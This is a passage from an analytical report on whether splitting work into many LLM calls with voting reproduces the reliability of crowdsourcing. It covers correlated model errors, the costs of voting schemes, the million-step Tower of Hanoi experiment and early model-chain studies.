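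*N* workers count as *N* independent workers if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if their errors are perfectly correlated. In between, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Aksu (2026) also derives this limit in *Odds Law*. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of eight votes with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6. At the same correlation, eighty votes would count as 3.2, and no number of votes would count as more than about 3.3.

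### Items on which the whole group fails

The effective number describes how steady the vote is, not how often it is right. Aksu also proves a result about accuracy. It assumes that whatever the workers share, such as a misleading question or a gap in their knowledge, gives each of them the same chance of being right on a given item, and that they otherwise err independently. As the group grows, the share of right votes settles at that chance. With two possible answers, the majority vote of a very large group therefore fails on exactly those items where the shared cause pushes each worker's chance of being right below one half.

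In two hypothetical jobs, a worker is right 80% of the time on average. In the first, the worker has a 95% chance of being right on half of the items and a 65% chance on the others. The error correlation is 0.14, so no group counts as more than about seven independent workers, yet a large enough group will get every item right by majority vote. In the second job, the chance of being right is 95% on three quarters of the items and 35% on the rest. A large group's majority vote will be right on only 75% of the items, which is worse than one worker's average of 80%.

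Ought's judges faced an item of the second kind when they read quotes that made adult activists sound like teenagers. Any sub-task that leaves out a necessary fact can mislead workers in the same way.

### Thirty answers from one model

Ought's question about the number of cells in a frog is a Fermi problem, which asks for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to measure. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used 529 such problems to test how much averaging helps. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models, which worked in teams of 2 to 30 copies. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2.

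Each error is the sum of the model's average error on that problem and the amount by which the particular answer departs from the model's average answer. Suppose a frog has a billion cells and a model's answers scatter around 100 billion. Averaging thirty answers removes most of the scatter, but the result will still be about 100 times too high.

On a single problem, a model's answers vary almost independently around their average. Fortuna and Bertalanič found correlations between −0.01 and 0.03 for these departures from the average. But across problems, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, because both included the model's average error on each problem. By the formula, thirty such answers count as 1.10 independent answers.

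Averaging the answers of a team of thirty reduced the error of a single answer by a median of only 1.7%. If the models' answers to each problem had been right on average, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Averaging helped more where a model's answers varied more. On a set of 15 questions about how many objects fill a container, it cut one model's error by 21.7%, although the median reduction across models was only 2.1%.

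Letting the copies see each other's answers did not help much either. After two rounds of revision, teams of five disagreed 93% less, but the error they shared was essentially unchanged. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. Little's crowd workers had a similar problem with blurry text, where they left earlier guesses alone if they fitted together.

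These models had at most 72 billion parameters and little room to reason, so stronger models may gain more from repeated attempts. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested a wider range of models. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, eight of which were available only through a provider's interface. The models voted to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers that might be popular misconceptions.

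Li and Hai measured latent correlation, which treats each yes-or-no vote as the result of a hidden score and estimates how closely two workers' scores move together. It is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so the two measures can't be compared directly. For repeated votes by one model, the median latent correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes was barely better than using a single vote. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also reports strongly correlated repeated judgements in every setting it examined, using seven open-weight models and 250 items.

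Thirty crowd workers don't have quite this problem, because they are thirty different people. The closer human comparison is asking one person the same question thirty times. Psychologists have found that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps, but less than averaging estimates from different people.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A developer could use different models instead. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined whether different models make different mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards with 349 and 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 13% and 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different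 companies and had different designs.

Random choice is a low baseline, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. People who didn't know the answers would probably also agree more often than chance. But shared errors do the same harm to a pipeline whatever their cause. A model that checks another's work will approve a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own company.

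*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. Fifteen models answered 305 questions about Colombian law, each with four options. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, but the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

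The vote was still much more accurate than a typical member, since the 15 models averaged about 75%. It was less accurate than Gemini partly because much weaker models had equal votes. The 98.4% figure also overstates what the group knew, because a model guessing among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

Some of the shared mistakes arose because the models lacked documents they needed, not because of their training. Two of the ten hardest questions depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include. Another depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models to know. Polling a hundred more models without these documents would have helped little, but adding the documents to the prompt might have fixed the problem.

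In Li and Hai's experiment, open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6. If each worker is right 80% of the time, their formula implies that at this correlation the majority of an unlimited number of similar workers would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one worker. So mixing models should help more than repeating one, but even a very large vote would remove only about a third of the errors.

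Several groups have calculated effective numbers for panels of model judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel that checked labels for e-commerce data.

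| Workers | Error correlation | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 answers from one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| 30 answers from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 | *SynthAVE* |
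| 5 open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |

The three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard weaker models found each item, and the correlation among leading models barely changed. Difficulty could still be the cause, because strong models may find different items hard than weak models do.

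Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the result. Good judges will all disagree with a wrong label, so they will appear to err together. If three judges each had a measured accuracy of 92%, 4% of the labels were wrong, and the judges' real mistakes were independent, their measured error correlation would still be about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the open-weight panel's results, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels would matter less.

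This problem also affects the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors, because wrong labels make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent mistakes. It is less likely to explain the Fermi results. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their items as possibly having wrong answers, and removing those items made little difference.

### People share tips and misconceptions

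Crowd workers weren't independent of each other either. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) studied four platforms, including Mechanical Turk, through 118 interviews in India and 1,364 surveys in India and the United States. Workers called each other about good tasks, chatted through night shifts and showed newcomers what to do, though the platforms hid most contact between workers from the people who posted tasks. One couple passed tasks back and forth so that the wife did the language work and the husband did the design work.

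Gray's group also posted a short task on Mechanical Turk that asked workers to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Of 4,856 responses, 41% came through online forums and 36% through searching the site. Discussing how to do a task might lead workers to the same wrong answer, though just finding it through a forum doesn't. In the survey, about 10% of workers said they typically asked a forum, friend or relative when they didn't understand the instructions. Mistakes are likely when instructions are unclear, so these conversations may spread one person's misreading to others.

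People can also make the same mistake without talking to each other. Ought's judges tended to believe the claims they read, whether or not they were true. People who learned a popular misconception at school are likely to repeat it, and a model trained on what people wrote may repeat it too. So adding people to a panel of models would not always add an independent view.

The evidence on people includes no figure comparable to those for models. Gray and colleagues measured contact between workers, not how often their errors coincided. The evidence does show that crowd workers were never fully independent, but a direct comparison requires people and models to answer the same questions.

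### People and models on the same items

Kohli made such a comparison using three datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item. In two of them, people judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the third, they chose which of two explanations better fits a short story. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,000 items from each dataset.

| Task | Effective number, models | Effective number, people |
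|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 5.79 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 4.78 |
| Choosing an explanation | 2.48 | 4.03 |

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items in the first set. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model, while a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

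This is the best direct evidence that models err more alike than people, but the comparison favours people. The right answer to each item was whatever most of the 100 people chose, so a misconception that most of them shared counted as correct, and models that avoided it counted as sharing an error. We can't tell how often this happened, because these items have no answer key apart from people's judgement.

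Careless mistakes may also make people look more independent. Someone who is tired or in a hurry might press the wrong button on almost any item, and a colleague is unlikely to slip on the same one. This lowers the correlation between people's errors without making anyone a better judge. Majority voting removes such slips well, which may be one reason redundancy was so useful with cheap crowd labour. If models make fewer slips, a larger proportion of their errors will be shared misunderstandings, and voting will remove fewer of them.

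The models' errors were probably more alike in this experiment, but how much more is uncertain. A fairer test would use questions whose answers don't depend on human opinion, such as estimates of measured quantities. It would also measure how often the majority was right, because a careless crowd could have a high effective number and still be less accurate than one good model.

Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses also resembled each other much more than people's did in creative work. The variety that Little saw when crowd workers invented company names on their own may therefore be harder to get from models.

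### Do different prompts help?

Giving copies of a model different instructions might lead them to make different mistakes. Nitarach tested this with gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level maths problems, taking a majority vote over eight attempts at each problem. In the ordinary version, all eight attempts used the same prompt. In the mixed versions, some attempts started with small cases, worked backwards or first identified the type of problem.

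The ordinary version solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Three mixtures of prompts, each run once, solved 40, 40 and 38. The ordinary version's score typically varied by about two problems between runs, so the experiment shows no benefit from mixing prompts. Replacing the model with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, lowered the average to 31.

Nitarach's explanation is that random variation had already made the attempts independent, based on an estimated correlation at or below zero. But the formula for this estimate always gives −1/(*N* − 1) when *N* attempts at a problem include both right and wrong answers. For eight attempts, it gives −0.14 whether three were right or six. It also treats each problem separately, so it could not have detected a tendency to fail on the same problems. The scores do show that varied prompts did not help on these problems, but the reason remains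 unclear.

Other experiments also found little benefit. In Hossain and colleagues' main panel, the errors of judges with different prompt styles were as similar as those of judges with the same style. *SynthAVE* reports that a new prompt added little compared with a new model family. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave five agents different ways to break down an estimate, the agents' combined error fell by 4.6%, but the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tried. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more varied, changed the error by about 1% at most.

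They also tried something close to Ought's decomposition of the frog question. Each model listed the factors in an estimate, and a program multiplied them. The share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The arithmetic was correct, but the models had often chosen the wrong factors, and several bad guesses multiplied together can be further off than one bad guess about the whole. Larger models might choose better factors, but this result is a reason not to assume that smaller steps are always easier to get right.

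### Do mixed models help?

Mixing models has worked better than mixing prompts, but the gains have usually been small. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than for teams of copies of the same models, but the mixture was not clearly better than a team of copies of its best member. None of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

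In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) looked for a better way to choose which models to combine. They tested 12 models on medical questions and found latent correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Picking the five most accurate models gave an error rate of 17.0%, while picking strong models that also added new information lowered it to 16.3%. A third method, which put more weight on avoiding models that gave the same answers, added weak models early and levelled off at about 17.3%.

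Hossain and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between independence and skill. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.88 to 3.83. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the leading models had a smaller advantage, and the mixed panel did better than those three, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Weaker judges therefore seem most useful when the strong ones are not much better.

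Models from different companies or families also don't reliably make different mistakes. *SynthAVE* reports an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference. In Hossain's study, judges from the same family were more alike on one dataset and less alike on another. A developer who wants independent votes has to measure the models' errors on items that have trusted answers and resemble the actual work.

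The same measurements can help a developer choose how many votes to require. Shared errors make a unanimous vote a less strict test. If each of five workers approves a bad answer 25% of the time, independent workers will all approve it about once in 1,000 cases, while perfectly correlated workers will do so once in four. Li and Hai used half of their items to choose a threshold for each panel, weighting accepted bad answers and rejected good ones by how serious each mistake was, and tested it on the other half. This reduced the weighted total of mistakes by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. About four fifths of the reduction came from using the weights, which a developer can do even when treating the workers as independent.

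## What does reliability cost with people and with models?

Every extra vote costs money, whether it comes from a person or a model. A requester who hires people also pays to find, test and train them, and on a small job this can cost more than the votes.

### Paying people

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) looked for people on Mechanical Turk who could reliably judge summaries of articles. They considered only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Of the 200 who took the first test, 62 failed an attention check, a question with instructions to ignore it and pick particular answers. Only 26 did well enough to continue, and 12 of those finished another hour of work. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12 workers.

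The first test also trained the workers, who read definitions and examples and then explained the instructions in their own words. Every new recruit has to take it, which adds about half an hour each. The $514 bought consistency more than accuracy. The 12 workers who qualified agreed with each other more closely than three researchers did on the same task, but they matched expert judgements less well than Zhang, Mille and colleagues had expected.

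Requesters keep checking once the real work starts. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2018) describes two common methods. One is to mix in questions whose answers the requester already knows. If these make up a tenth of the tasks, the requester pays for 11% more work than the job contains. The other is to give each item to several workers, often combining their answers with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. A program starts with the majority answer to each item and estimates each worker's accuracy by treating those answers as correct. It then works out the most likely answers again, giving more weight to the accurate workers, and repeats both steps until the answers settle. The weighting helps because some people are more careful than others. Ten calls to one model with the same prompt all have the same expected accuracy, so weighting them this way gives no benefit.

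Recruiting people also takes time. Little posted 2,648 tasks that paid one cent each, and workers finished only five of them within ten seconds. A program that hires people may have to run for hours or days, so he built a toolkit that saves each answer, which lets the program stop and restart without paying for the same answer twice.

### Paying for tokens

Model providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026).

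At these prices, a person can cost less than a model. Zhang, Mille and colleagues paid $7.50 an hour for the longer test, plus a 20% fee to Mechanical Turk, which comes to 15 cents a minute. For 15 cents, Fable writes 3,750 tokens. A model that reasons at length can easily write more than that about a question a person would answer in a minute.

The developer also pays to resend the instructions with every call. Suppose they are 20,000 tokens long, or about 15,000 words. A person would need an hour to read them, which would cost $9, but could then do many tasks from memory. Sending the instructions to Fable with each of 1,000 calls would cost $160 at the full price.

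Providers reduce this cost by storing text that a developer sends repeatedly. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens when Fable reads stored text, a fortieth of the normal price, so the 1,000 readings would cost about $4 plus a small charge for storage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a smaller discount, from $10 to $1.

These discounts don't help with material that changes with every call. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (2026) warns that splitting a labelling job further adds to the cost of processing instructions and input, and notes that one worker can sometimes do several related sub-tasks more cheaply. Its example is GLiNER2, a small model that picks out names, extracts structured data and classifies text in a single pass.

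Developers also pay more for speed. Anthropic halves its prices for batch processing, in which the developer submits many requests together and waits for the results. This suits the plumber's 400 receipts, which workers can read in any order, but is little use when each step depends on the one before. Fable also has a fast mode that costs twice as much and runs up to 2.5 times as fast.

### A chain of 1,000 steps

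Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, each worker gets a step right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and a single wrong step spoils the result. With one worker per step, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If three workers do each step and the majority decides, about three steps in 10,000 go wrong, so the job succeeds 74% of the time. With five workers per step, it succeeds 99% of the time.

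The table gives the price of each arrangement. People take one minute per step and are paid 15 cents for it. Models read 1,000 tokens and write 500 per step, at undiscounted prices. All workers are assumed to be equally accurate, which a requester would have to test.

| Workers per step | Chance of no error | People | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | $150 | $0.35 | $7 | $28 |
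| 3 | 74% | $450 | $1.05 | $21 | $84 |
| 5 | 99% | $750 | $1.75 | $35 | $140 |

Recruiting 12 people as Zhang, Mille and colleagues did would add $514, about 40% of the total cost even with five workers per step. People would also need at least 17 hours, because each step has to wait for the previous one. If finding someone for the next step took ten minutes each time, the chain would take more than a week. A model that answered each step in ten seconds would finish in under three hours.

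If the developer can check the finished result for free, she can spend less by using three Sol workers per step instead of five and starting again whenever the chain fails. This costs about $28 on average, compared with $35 for five. But retrying a chain with one worker per step would take about 23,000 attempts and cost about $162,000.

All these figures depend on workers making different mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that every worker gets a given step wrong. Only 37% of 1,000-step chains (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) will contain no such step, and no amount of voting can raise the success rate above that. Copies of one model often repeat each other's mistakes, so the rate for models may be higher than 0.1%.

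Mistakes in different steps can also be related, which can make a chain more reliable than the calculation predicts. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a paper on value-added tax, points out that errors may cluster on the same hard cases. If all of a worker's mistakes fell in one job out of 100, the other 99 would succeed without any voting. But errors introduced at hand-overs can make the result worse than predicted. Arbuzov and colleagues object to applying the same calculation to the tokens in a long answer, because only a small share of tokens involve decisions that matter. The 0.004% figure therefore assumes equally difficult, unrelated steps, and real jobs may do much better or worse.

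### Checking an answer

A developer can have the first answer checked and ask for a new one if it fails the check, instead of paying a second worker to repeat the step. Aksu shows that the odds of an accepted answer being right are the odds before checking multiplied by β/α, where β is the chance that the checker accepts a right answer and α is the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

If a worker is right 99% of the time and a model checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the odds that an answer is right rise from 99 to 1 before the check to 1,881 to 1 once it is accepted. The 1,000-step chain then succeeds 59% of the time, with about two calls per step. A majority vote of three workers also takes about two calls per step if the developer calls the third worker only when the first two disagree, and the chain then succeeds 74% of the time.

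A program can be a much better checker. If a test accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones, the chain succeeds 90% of the time with slightly more than one model call per step. The rule assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the worker's, which is more plausible when the checker is a program than when it is another copy of the same model.

### Voting until one answer leads

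A developer can also let the number of votes depend on the step. She keeps collecting answers until one of them is *k* votes ahead of every other. If there are two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability *p*, the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

The reason is that every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a counterpart, with every vote switched, that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The first sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its counterpart. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins.

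When workers are right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes takes an average of 3.06 votes per step, and the 1,000-step chain succeeds 99.9% of the time. A majority of five, stopping once three workers agree, uses an average of 3.03 votes per step, but the chain fails about ten times as often. Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so a 99,000-step chain with a lead of four is about as reliable as a 1,000-step chain with a lead of three.

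Like majority voting, this method works only if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. If workers are right 40% of the time, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes and less than 2% of the time when it is ten. The method also suits models better than people, because a requester may have to wait for another worker every time the vote is close.

### A million moves without a mistake

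In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this kind of voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Each call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, made one move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. If the previous move had not moved the smallest disk, the model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returned its move and the new position, which the system passed to the next call.

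Meyerson's group required a lead of three votes. They discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers often came from confused reasoning. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, while shorter ones were wrong about once in 1,000. With people, answering too quickly can be a sign of unreliable work. One of Zhang and Mille's workers, whose ratings agreed poorly with the others', had often submitted them in less time than it takes to read the article.

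Discarding suspect answers had its largest effect on shared mistakes. When the group kept long answers and repaired their formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than would be expected if their errors were independent. Discarding the suspect answers removed some of these shared mistakes.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, but one step took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson's group published for that step, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, treated disk 14, not disk 2, as the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. One answer put disk 13 at the start of the list and another put it at the end. Votes had to match exactly to be counted together, so the misreading split the wrong votes between two answers, which made it easier for the right one to pull ahead.

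### What the million moves cost

The cost table in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* lists an estimated $3,500 for the run, or a third of a cent per move. With three answers per move and an average of 538 output tokens per answer, the model would write about 1.7 billion tokens. That many output tokens from Fable 5.2 would cost about $68,000. Paying people 15 cents per answer would cost about $470,000, not including recruitment.

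The model with the cheapest tokens would not have been the cheapest to run. gpt-4.1-nano cost a quarter as much per token as gpt-4.1-mini, but it got 36% of moves wrong, so it would have needed a lead of 29 votes, at an estimated total cost of $41,900. The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer mistakes than gpt-4.1-mini but would have cost more, at $9,400.

Meyerson's group also calculated that the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves given to each worker, because workers with more moves are less likely to get every one right and produce matching answers. In the crowdsourcing formula, by contrast, smaller pieces cost more because every worker has to read the instructions, a fixed cost that Meyerson's calculation leaves out. Leaving it out was reasonable for this puzzle, since input tokens account for only about a fifth of the estimated $3,500. It would not be reasonable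 for a job in which every worker had to read a long contract to judge one clause.

The researchers supplied the strategy and set the size of the steps because they wanted to study how well models carry out instructions. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, calls the result "flawless execution of a known plan" in its summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). A short conventional program could also have solved the puzzle. Knowing the solution made the experiment easier to set up, because the researchers could try models on random moves, mark the answers automatically, and work out how large a lead they needed before paying for the full run.

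### When some steps are harder than others

The moves in the Tower of Hanoi are about equally easy. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of pieces on a line swap places by sliding and jumping. They supplied the strategy and required a lead of three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces in each group, 16% with 12 and none with 13. A puzzle with 13 pieces in each group takes only 195 moves.

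GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 pieces per group and 96% with 16, but none with 15, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. In the 15-piece version, it got certain moves wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. These hard moves mostly differed between models, which is one reason to try a mixture of models on this puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to give workers slightly larger pieces. Whenever the first votes on a move disagreed, they asked the model to work out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. If a wrong move causes a contradiction a few moves later, the model can go back and correct it. With this change, o4-mini solved 76% of the 13-piece puzzles and GPT-5.2 solved all the 15-piece ones. The remedy uses more tokens at the difficult moves, and it doesn't help if the first votes all agree on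 a wrong answer.

### When nobody supplies the steps

Meyerson's group ran a smaller experiment in which gpt-4.1-mini chose its own steps for multiplying large numbers. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and others voted on the proposals. The system also voted on the answers to the smaller problems and on the combined results. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but people have known good ways to split up multiplication for centuries, and the model's training data almost certainly included them.

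Voting worked much less well on programming. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports results for 30 workers on 55 coding tasks. On 23 of the tasks, at least half of the workers failed, so a simple majority vote would fail on 42% of the 55. All 30 workers failed on at least one task. A developer with a reliable test needs only one working program, so she could solve some of the tasks where the majority vote fails, but someone has to write the test.

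Ought's question about what career a person should pursue is harder still, because there is no agreed list of steps and a developer can't mark a sample of answers in advance to find out how many votes are needed.

### Which costs remain?

A developer who uses models doesn't have to recruit, screen or wait for workers. Testing a model once covers every copy until the provider changes the model, and all the copies can use the same protocol, as Shah expected. Repeated votes are also much cheaper, at least when the model writes little for each one.

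Somebody still has to find a good plan. Suppose an engineer spends ten hours choosing the steps, writing the prompts and testing them. At $27 an hour, roughly what the flash organisations paid, this costs $270, almost eight times the $35 for a 1,000-step chain with five Sol workers per step. If she runs 100 similar jobs, the design costs $2.70 per job. For a job she will run only once, it may be cheaper to give the whole task to one capable model and check the result.

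Developers also still need trusted answers to measure their workers' errors. When no program can supply these answers, developers have to pay people for them again. If three screened people each spent a minute on each of 500 test items, their answers would cost $225, and finding workers like Zhang and Mille's would cost another $514. The total, $739, is about 21 times the cost of the Sol chain. The developer would also need new test items whenever the job changed substantially.

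## How have pipelines of model calls done in practice?

The crowd studies imply that jobs with separate parts should split well, that mistakes in one step should carry into the next, and that fixed plans should fail when workers learn something new. Researchers have been building complete pipelines since 2021, and these provide direct evidence on these points. The earliest pipelines show why splitting jobs helped and what designers had to change, but they used models far weaker than today's, so they are poor evidence of how much splitting helps now.

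### The first chains

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) described how to break a task into several model calls, with the output of one call going into the next. The paper first appeared in 2021, when models often failed at tasks with several requirements. In one example, the task was to rewrite blunt feedback on a presentation with three faults, such as too many words on the slides, so that it was friendlier and gave advice on each fault. A single call wrote a mostly impersonal paragraph that did not give concrete advice on all three. In the chain, the first step listed the faults, the second suggested remedies for each, and the third wrote the paragraph.

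Twenty people did tasks with and without a chain of model calls, and got better results with the chain about 82% of the time. They could edit the output of each step before passing it on, so some of the improvement may have come from their corrections rather than from splitting the task.

Wu, Terry and Cai argued that crowd workflows and chains of model calls guard against different weaknesses. People can keep only so much in mind and don't want to work on one task for long. The models of 2021 were bad at reasoning in several steps, repeated themselves in long texts and reacted strongly to small changes in wording. A designer who copies a crowd workflow might therefore divide the job in places that suit people but not models. In both chains and crowd workflows, though, an early error can spoil everything after it.

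The research group EleutherAI tested factored cognition on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, using arithmetic such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1). One prompt contained ten examples with only the final answers, while the other contained examples that simplified the expression one step at a time.

| Levels of nesting | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

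Padding the answer-only prompt with blank tokens gave GPT-3 more computation without written steps and made it slightly less accurate, so the benefit came from the steps themselves.

Step-by-step accuracy was below 44% at two levels and below 29% at three, the accuracy expected if each extra level were as hard as the first. It probably fell short because GPT-3 had to copy out the rest of the expression at every step. The share of badly formed answers, such as those with unbalanced brackets, rose from 4.5% to 46%.

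GPT-3 wrote all these steps in one response, so it had the whole problem in its context throughout. EleutherAI also tried using separate calls to evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions. Some calls listed the values needed and others combined them. Accuracy was 22% at one level, compared with 2.8% without splitting. It fell to 5.7% at two levels (0.6% without splitting) and 0.9% at three (zero without splitting). Each level doubled the number of values needed, and a single wrong value could make the answer wrong.

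GPT-3 scored 22.5% on harder word problems with five possible answers when given worked examples, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the examples left out large conceptual leaps. Splitting problems into steps had helped with sums, where the procedure was known, but it didn't help when GPT-3 had to find the procedure itself.

### Rebuilding crowd workflows with models

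*LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct test of the comparison with crowds. Each student on a 2023 course at Carnegie Mellon rebuilt one of seven published crowd workflows with an OpenAI model and compared it with a single prompt. Classmates judged 16 of the 19 versions listed to be correct replicas, and 10 of the 19 did better than the single prompt. The students scored their own work, on as few as three test cases, so the reasons they gave for success or failure are more useful than the totals.

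Three of the four versions of CrowdForge's workflow beat a single prompt, but only one of the three versions of the sorting workflow from *Break It Down* did. The one student who rebuilt Turkomatic got an essay in which a university's mascot was both a Scot and an owl, because two sub-tasks had produced conflicting facts and the model included both. A person merging the paragraphs would probably have noticed the contradiction and dropped one of the facts. Few crowd workflows include a step for resolving contradictions, because people tend to do it without being asked.

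Crowd workers also had help from the software they used. In Find-Fix-Verify, a workflow for shortening text, some workers mark passages that could be shorter, others rewrite them, and a third group votes on the rewrites. People marked passages with a mouse, so every marked passage was in the text. The model had to type the passages out and often changed the wording, which made it hard to put the edits back into the text. One student fixed this by instructing the model that the passages had to appear in the original.

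Two of the three students who rebuilt Find-Fix-Verify dropped the vote or replaced it with a grammar correction. One believed that models didn't vary in effort and accuracy as people do. Wu, Zhu and colleagues disagreed because the same prompt can produce different answers. A vote can remove occasional slips, but it does little to remove mistakes that copies of one model share.

Little's crowd workers had produced less varied ideas after seeing earlier ones. The students saw the same tendency in their models, but it was easier to overcome, since asking for ideas different from the examples reduced it.

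Later systems also had formatting problems. *MASLab* (2025) examined a method in which a model first recruits a team by listing its members in a set format. With a small model, format errors caused more than half of the failures on two of three tests. This was an unusually bad case, but it shows that a pipeline can fail even if its models understand the task.

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt three crowd workflows with gpt-3.5-turbo and measured their cost.

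| Job | Single prompt | Model pipeline | Original crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list into categories | 24 seconds | 44 minutes, 18,898 calls | 43 hours for three lists |
| Shortening a text | 9 seconds | 105 seconds, 127 calls | 44 minutes to 8 hours |
| Writing a short story | 22 seconds | 24 minutes, 2,398 calls | Not reported |

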